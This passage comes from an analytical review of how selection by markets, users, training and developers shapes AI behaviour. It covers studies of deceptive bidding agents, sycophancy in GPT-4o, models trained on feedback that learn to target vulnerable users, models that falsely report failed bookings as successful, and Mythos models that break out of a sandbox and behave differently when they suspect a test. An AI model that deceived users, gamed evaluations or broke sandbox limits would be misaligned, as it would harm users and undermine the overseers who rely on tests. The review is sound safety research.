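Selection worked against aggression when agents made no accidental moves. Accidental moves removed most of aggression's disadvantage, but on average it still did no better than chance. Results differed between models. When agents made accidental moves and most of them were aggressive, aggression took over in 52 percent of runs for one set of GPT-5.4 Mini strategies and in 77 percent for one set from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

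Better strategy-writing also helped aggressive strategies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, the rate of takeover by aggressive ones rose from 2 to 23 percent in evenly mixed populations that played without mistakes.

Cooperation did much worse in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. After each round of games, users compared payoffs with a random peer and were somewhat more likely to copy the peer's choices if the peer had earned more. The team ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run.

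One game doubled every contribution to a common fund and divided the total equally among the group. In groups of four, 40 percent of users ended up with public-spirited agents, and the groups achieved 65 percent of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, those figures fell to 11 and 4 percent. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. Selection between groups is also stronger when the groups are small.

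Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two studies reached such different results. A likely reason is that retaliation works differently in pairs and groups. In a pair, an agent that stops cooperating after a betrayal hurts only the partner that betrayed it. In the groups, agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so withholding a contribution hurt cooperators and free-riders alike.

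### When two outcomes are both stable

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied agents that could read their opponents' code. They had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play for it, with one of three objectives: maximize its payoff, maximize its payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten separate runs, and the agents could rewrite their programs nine times in each run.

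No agent in this study reproduced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instead calculated what selection would do, using the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{\mathsf{T}}A\mathbf{x}\right]$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of type *i* in the population, and *A* is the table of average payoffs for each type against each other type. The first term in the brackets is type *i*'s average payoff against the current population, and the second is the average payoff across the whole population. A type therefore spreads when its payoff is above the population average.

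In the Coin Game, players collect colored coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the opponent's color lowers the opponent's score by two points. The plain payoff-maximizers eliminated both the cooperative and the deceptive agents, whatever the starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable.

Tit for tat and constant defection are likewise both stable, and they show why. In this version of the game, two cooperators score 3 each in a round, two defectors score 1 each, and a defector scores 5 against a cooperator, who scores 0. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, two constant defectors earn 10 each, and when the two strategies meet, tit for tat earns 9 and the defector 14. A lone player of either strategy therefore does worse than the majority, with a defector earning 14 against 30 and a tit-for-tat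 player earning 9 against 10. Tit for tat spreads once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6 percent.

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if a rare alternative can't spread once nearly everyone uses it. Both strategies in this example are stable, so showing that one is stable wouldn't rule out a cooperative outcome. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents misled rival programs rather than people, so their success is weak evidence about whether agents will lie to the people they serve.

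### The claim that deception is stable

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy for agents competing for contracts. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two bidders try to win over a client who can't see the bidders' true abilities, prices or schedules. After a session of up to five turns, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions.

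All six models won more contracts after rewriting their instructions. When the instructions allowed deception, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview rose from 12 to 56 percent. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent.

Those results don't show that deception is stable, because each agent revised its instructions only once, after one session, and no agent replaced another. Testing stability would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and seeing whether the honest bidders spread. It would also require the reverse, because both populations might be stable.

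Even when nobody had mentioned deception, the six models said something false in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before revising anything, and in 90 to 98 percent afterward. The experiment therefore shows that models that already lied began lying in more of their turns, not that honest models became deceptive.

The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret. The starting figures match those from a separate test in which each bidder submitted one proposal without any debate. In that test, the two bidders' win rates add up to no more than 16 percent for any model, even though the client was told to pick one of the two. In debates between agents that had revised nothing, the two rates add up to 100 percent. Qwen's 56 percent is close to the 50 percent an average bidder would win against a single rival, so its apparent improvement may be largely due to an unusually low starting figure.

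The scenarios gave honest bidders little chance to win on merit. In the one the paper prints in full, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants. The client was told to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and never learned whether the winner kept its promise.

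GPT-4o served as both the client and the auditor that counted lies, so it could have missed the same falsehood in both roles. A human check of 50 sessions reduced this concern, since the reviewers agreed with the client's choice in 96 percent of them and agreed well with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. A more serious weakness is that lying had no consequences in the experiment.

Ying and colleagues also tried guiding agents toward honesty, using ten scenarios and three models. They told the agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, but the original permission to deceive still applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this guidance. However, Gemini and Kimi-K2 made more than five distinct false claims per session under the guidance, compared with fewer than four for unguided agents. The paper calls this count "deception intensity", and the team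 concluded from the increase that honest agents need more intense rhetoric to compete. Because the guided agents told more lies in fewer turns, their success is little evidence of how honest agents would fare.

A further claim is that deceptive strategies carry over to new situations better than honest ones. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every time after guidance toward deception and 67 percent of the time after guidance toward honesty. If each scenario counts once, that is nine wins against six, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

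Agents that rewrite themselves can also get worse without competition. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents became less safe, sometimes abruptly, as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks. *SEABench* (2026) calls such a change *endogenous misalignment* when it comes from an agent's own updates under ordinary pressure from users, without an attacker. To separate the effect of competition from the effect of rewriting, Ying and colleagues would have needed agents that revised their instructions after randomly assigned wins and losses.

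### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

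This was one round of selection among messages, and its effects persisted in the model's parameters. The table shows how the text-feedback models did against the originals and how often GPT-4o judged their messages misleading.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
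| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the clearest case, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. In one post, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. By contrast, Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation.

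The percentages that El and Zou emphasize make the trade-off look larger and clearer than it was. They pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Their headline figures for elections come from different models. The 14 percent rise is only 0.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the spread among three measurements of the untrained model, from 1.8 to 2.5 percent.

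El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. On social media, disinformation rose by 77 percent for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three combinations of model and method. The gains in persuasion were more consistent. In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 choices.

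The experiment has no equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, which here would mean training a model on randomly chosen messages. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40 percent more likely to misrepresent a product but won barely more than half their contests, so the audience can hardly have rewarded misrepresentation much. Training the model on its own writing may have been enough to cause the increase, and a neutral condition would have tested this.

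### What separates honest from deceptive outcomes

These experiments differ in what did the selecting, what the next round inherited, and whether anything controlled for changes that would have happened anyway.

| Study | Selector | What was inherited | Rounds | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Profit and bankruptcy | Reworded prompt | 25 | Random removal |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Wealth at the end of the game | Survivors' strategies, as advice | 10 | None |
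| Zúñiga Bolívar | Game scores | Attitude | Until one attitude remained | Takeovers expected by chance |
| Willis and colleagues | Users copying better-paid peers | Choice of model and attitude | 2,000 | None |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Replicator equation | Objective | Calculated only | None |
| Ying and colleagues | Client's choice, then self-revision | Agent's own new instructions | 1 | None for random feedback |
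| El and Zou | Simulated audience | Trained parameters | 1 | Untrained model only |

Good behavior did best where someone could observe how an agent had acted and respond in a way that affected its success. Pilgrim and colleagues' accuracy market fined every wrong answer, and partners in the prisoner's dilemma could retaliate. Good behavior did worse in large anonymous groups, where nobody could single out a free-rider, and in the bidding scenarios, where nobody ever exposed a lie. The starting mix and the model that wrote the strategies also mattered. Vallinder and Hughes tested the effect of observation directly by showing donors only a partner's own last gift. With less information about the past, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and didn't develop among Gemini agents. The evidence on deception is only suggestive, because none of these experiments both varied how often lies were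 exposed and let exposure affect which agents were copied.

Unlike in the bidding scenarios, buyers in the simulated used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026) rated sellers after each purchase. One fraudster controlled some of the twelve sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When the fraudster controlled three sellers, they earned less than 5 percent of all revenue, so each made on average less than a sixth as much as an honest seller. Even when the fraudster controlled nine, they earned only 10 to 17 percent. If revenue had determined which sellers were copied, honest sellers would have become more common.

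That market didn't copy sellers, and revenue differs from profit because a bad car presumably costs its seller less. Buyers didn't consistently avoid low-rated sellers, even though honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while those of fraudulent sellers fell to about half. Trade shrank as fraud spread, so the fraud probably hurt honest sellers too.

Researchers could vary how often a selector checks by slightly changing the arithmetic market so that it charges for tokens, checks only some answers, and fines the wrong ones it finds. A typical agent in the final accuracy market uses 443 tokens and gets 6 percent of its answers wrong, while a typical agent in the final token market uses 160 tokens and gets 90 percent wrong. The less accurate agent would save 283 units a round on tokens but pay 420 more in fines if the market checked every answer. Careful work is more profitable only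 if the market checks more than about 67 percent of answers. If tokens cost a tenth as much, checking 7 percent would be enough.

A decisive test of whether selection favors deception would need bidders that can lie and contracts that some of them can honestly fulfill. Clients would discover a set fraction of the lies after hiring, and their later choices would determine which bidders' prompts were copied. Some runs would start with 95 percent honest bidders and others with 95 percent deceptive ones. In a neutral condition, clients would choose at random. The auditor would use a different model from the clients.

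Under the condition *q* < *g*/(*g* + *L*), a bidder that gains 10 units from an undetected lie and loses 40 from an exposed one benefits from lying only when clients discover fewer than 20 percent of lies. If honest bidders spread above that rate and deceptive ones below it, regardless of which type was more common at the start, the selector's ability to check would largely decide the outcome, as Boudry and Friederich's argument suggests. If deception kept spreading well above the 20 percent rate because agents had learned to recognize which clients never check, that would strongly support Hendrycks's worry about conditional behavior.

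Even if the population is honest at the end of such a test, it might only have adapted to inspection. To find out, researchers would have to give the surviving agents a kind of work that no client checked during selection, with clear opportunities to profit from lying, and compare their behavior with that of agents from the neutral condition. No experiment so far has included this step, so the results do not show whether agents are disposed to cooperate or only appear cooperative.

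## What developers, users and markets have selected for so far

Developers rarely explain how they chose between two versions of a product. OpenAI did so in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then the main model behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

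The flattering version then generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and tracks how they react. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these results and released the update because of the users' reactions. It completed the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

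The thumbs-up signal and the A/B test both relied on users' immediate reactions, so the A/B test was a poor check on the signal. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who rates a single answer can't tell what a month of such answers would be like. The expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, came closest to noticing the problem.

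Boudry expects people to weed out visible faults, and here they did so in three days. But this fault was blatant, and withdrawing the update removed only the excess sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models, including a version of GPT-4o from five months before the update. They gave the models 2,000 posts describing conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

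OpenAI also changed how it selects models, promising to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block releases.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Cheng's team also ran two experiments on how people react to sycophancy. In one, 804 people read an AI's verdict on a hypothetical conflict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, people who got flattering answers rated them about 9 percent higher in quality than others rated critical answers, and were 13 percent more inclined to use the model again. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict. The two groups called their model objective or fair about equally often, so many people apparently didn't notice the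 flattery.

In the live experiment, however, the researchers had instructed the alternative chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Users' preference for approval over condemnation doesn't show that they would prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week trial, people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with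 their real social lives than people assigned to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users' choices therefore favored a trait that seems to have left people slightly worse off.

Making models more flattering than they already are doesn't seem to win more users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4 mini unmodified and with three sets of instructions, one "objective" and two sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 82 percent of the time, the unmodified model 60 percent, and the most sycophantic version 9 percent. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly above the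 unmodified model. With only about fifty people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra flattery can put people off. The 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away, some after talking to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. For a version told to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already give close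 to the amount of validation users like best.

Biologists call selection toward an intermediate value *stabilizing selection*. In a simple version, a model's appeal *w* falls with the square of the distance between its level of flattery *s* and the level users like best, *s*\*:

$$w = 1 - k\,(s - s^*)^2$$

Suppose flattery runs from 0 to 10, users like 6 best, and a model's appeal falls by *k* times the square of its distance from 6, where *k* is 0.01. A model at 5 then loses 1 percent of its appeal, one at 10 loses 16 percent, and one at 0 loses 36 percent. If real preferences look like this, the market won't push flattery up without limit, and a developer can reduce it a little at almost no commercial loss, though removing it altogether would be expensive.

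The level of flattery people prefer probably depends on what they want from a conversation. Ibrahim's participants talked about personal dilemmas, where feeling understood was part of the appeal. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a correct answer or a financial result, so a chatbot that only agreed was less helpful. Selection among companion apps could therefore favor much more flattery than selection among AI financial advisers.

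Developers can also change what training favors by changing whose ratings they use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers, of the kind developers use in training. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28 percent of the time, less agreeable 20 percent of the time, and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of that gap came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made an invalid moral claim, the gap grew to 23 percentage points. In another collection, which had raters from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly favored the less agreeable answers.

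### The model that users kept

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of the posts. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of the most committed users rather than users in general.

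OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some paying customers needed time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people.

GPT-4o lost by that count, but fitness also includes influence on later variants. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's defenders directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which far more people used. A small group of users can therefore spread a trait widely if the developer designs it into the next model. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, though, and OpenAI didn't copy all of GPT-4o's traits. Fortune reports that GPT-4o's remaining users complained about guardrails in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had added partly to discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed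 with GPT-4o.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. If users campaign for the models they are attached to, models that inspire attachment will last longer. This slightly weakens the human control over copying on which Boudry relies, because the people who decide which models continue may include people influenced by one of those models. The effect was limited in this case, since the protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by only six months.

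### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. The votes produce a ranking that influences journalists, investors and developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

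To see how much this could help, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points above its true level by luck alone, as in the earlier best-of-100 example. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that is a weak reason to doubt the test with identical copies.

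Luck inflates a score without making the model worse. Selecting the best of many versions does harm when the versions also differ in a trait that voters reward but shouldn't. Bhattacharjee's results suggest that agreeableness could be such a trait, since Arena voters tended to prefer agreeable answers even when the user's moral claim was invalid. A company that picks the top scorer of 27 versions will tend to pick one that agrees too readily, unless it tests for this separately. Neither study shows that Meta's chosen version was unusually sycophantic.

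Training on data from the leaderboard has a stronger effect than choosing among finished versions. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena results rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The version ranked on the leaderboard also wasn't necessarily the one customers could use. A company could therefore enter a version that pleased voters and sell another, and buyers would then learn little from the ranking about what they were getting.

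### Training on user feedback

Before OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such a signal could do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users of a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and rate its answers. They then trained the model to make well-rated behavior more likely, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the simulated users talked to the model as if to a therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in.

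When every simulated user did this, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior within a few rounds. When only 2 percent did, it learned to identify those users from cues in their background information and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement gains *g* in ratings from susceptible users, who make up a share *v* of the total, and loses *L* with everyone else. Encouraging everybody raises the average rating only if

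$$\frac{g}{L} > \frac{1-v}{v}$$

If 2% of users are susceptible (*v* = 0.02), training favors a model that encourages every user only if the gain from each susceptible user, *g*, is more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. A model that encourages only the susceptible users gains *vg* and loses nothing, so training favors it however small *v* is, as long as the model can recognize those users and produces the behavior often enough for training to strengthen it.

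The model that targeted the 2 percent scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The team tried adding ordinary safety data to the training, which improved models' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. In another setting, where the model had learned to claim that failed ticket bookings had succeeded, the team used a second model to filter out bad conversations. That stopped the false claims, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

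The researchers simulated these users and built in their weakness for bad advice. El and Zou's later experiment also relied mainly on a simulated audience. The closest real case is OpenAI's update, where a similar signal probably contributed to flattery that many people noticed. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the A/B test would still have looked good, the expert testers might have seen nothing odd, and OpenAI might have kept the update.

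Developers now give models more of the information that such targeting requires. Bhattacharjee's team tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Models therefore already respond to who is asking, the ability that training on user feedback exploited in Williams's experiment. Neither result shows that training taught a model to seek out susceptible people.

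### Recalls and lawsuits

OpenAI selected against a harmful trait when it withdrew the April update. This worked because the company noticed the problem and had an earlier version to restore. Courts can add pressure when a company is slow to act or benefits from the harm.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states filed separately but coordinated and shared lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged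 people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it protects younger users with measures such as parental controls and break reminders, and that it will keep strengthening its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Lawsuits can make flattery less profitable by raising the penalty *L* in the earlier condition *q* < *g*/(*g* + *L*). Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. If a design earned a company $1 billion when it went unpenalized and lost the company $18 billion when a court penalized it, the design would be profitable only if the chance of a penalty was below about 5 percent.

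Courts, however, select among variants slowly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and had retired it from ChatGPT eight months before the eight states sued. A penalty can't affect a variant that the company has already retired, so it works only by changing what the company builds next. Courts also respond best to harm that leaves evidence, such as an injury or a death. The small loss of satisfaction in Ibrahim's three-week trial would be very hard for any one user to notice, let alone prove.

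The remedy matters as much as the amount. Part of the states' case is that OpenAI misled consumers and failed to disclose known risks, which a company could address by adding warnings without changing the model's behavior. The states also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, which would change that behavior directly. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that those models are aligned with human values. Much would then depend on alignment tests, which have become harder to interpret.

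### Fewer violations in tests

Anthropic's recent models improved greatly on one such test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company put models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent. On its face, this is what Boudry's argument predicts, since a developer found a fault and the next release showed it much less often.

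The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves rather than what it can do. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and said this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

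Suppose, for illustration, that the 96 percent figure also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test. Let *t* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* its violation rate in those scenarios, and *u* its rate in the others. The overall rate is then

$$t\,a + (1-t)\,u$$

An overall violation rate of 3.1 percent could come from a model that violates the rules 3.1 percent of the time whether or not it suspects a test (*a* = *u* = 0.031), or from one that never violates them when it suspects a test but does so 78 percent of the time when it doesn't. The first model is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but the second may be worse than Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test.

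The calculation shows how little we can infer from the overall rate, but it doesn't make the second model likely. The 96 percent comes from a different test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it. An honest model might also remark that an artificial setup looks artificial, then behave as it would anywhere else. A third explanation is that Mythos 5.2 learned to behave well in this kind of scenario without changing much elsewhere, as the older Claude models did when Kutasov's team trained them on cases resembling a test.

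Splitting the results by whether the model voiced suspicion of a test would help. In 1,000 scenarios with these rates, the model would voice no suspicion in about 40 and break the rules in 31. If one or two of the violations fell among those 40, suspicion would seem to make no difference. If nearly all of them did, the model would be behaving well mainly when it suspected a test. Even this comparison relies on the model revealing its suspicions, and penalizing visible misbehavior can teach a model to conceal it.

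A good record outside tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by the independent evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

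METR's judgment predates Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't show whether that model's improvement is real. But if models have been safe so far mostly because their abilities are limited, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence of whether selection has produced well-disposed models. Developers also select for greater ability with every release, which steadily weakens any protection that limited ability provides.
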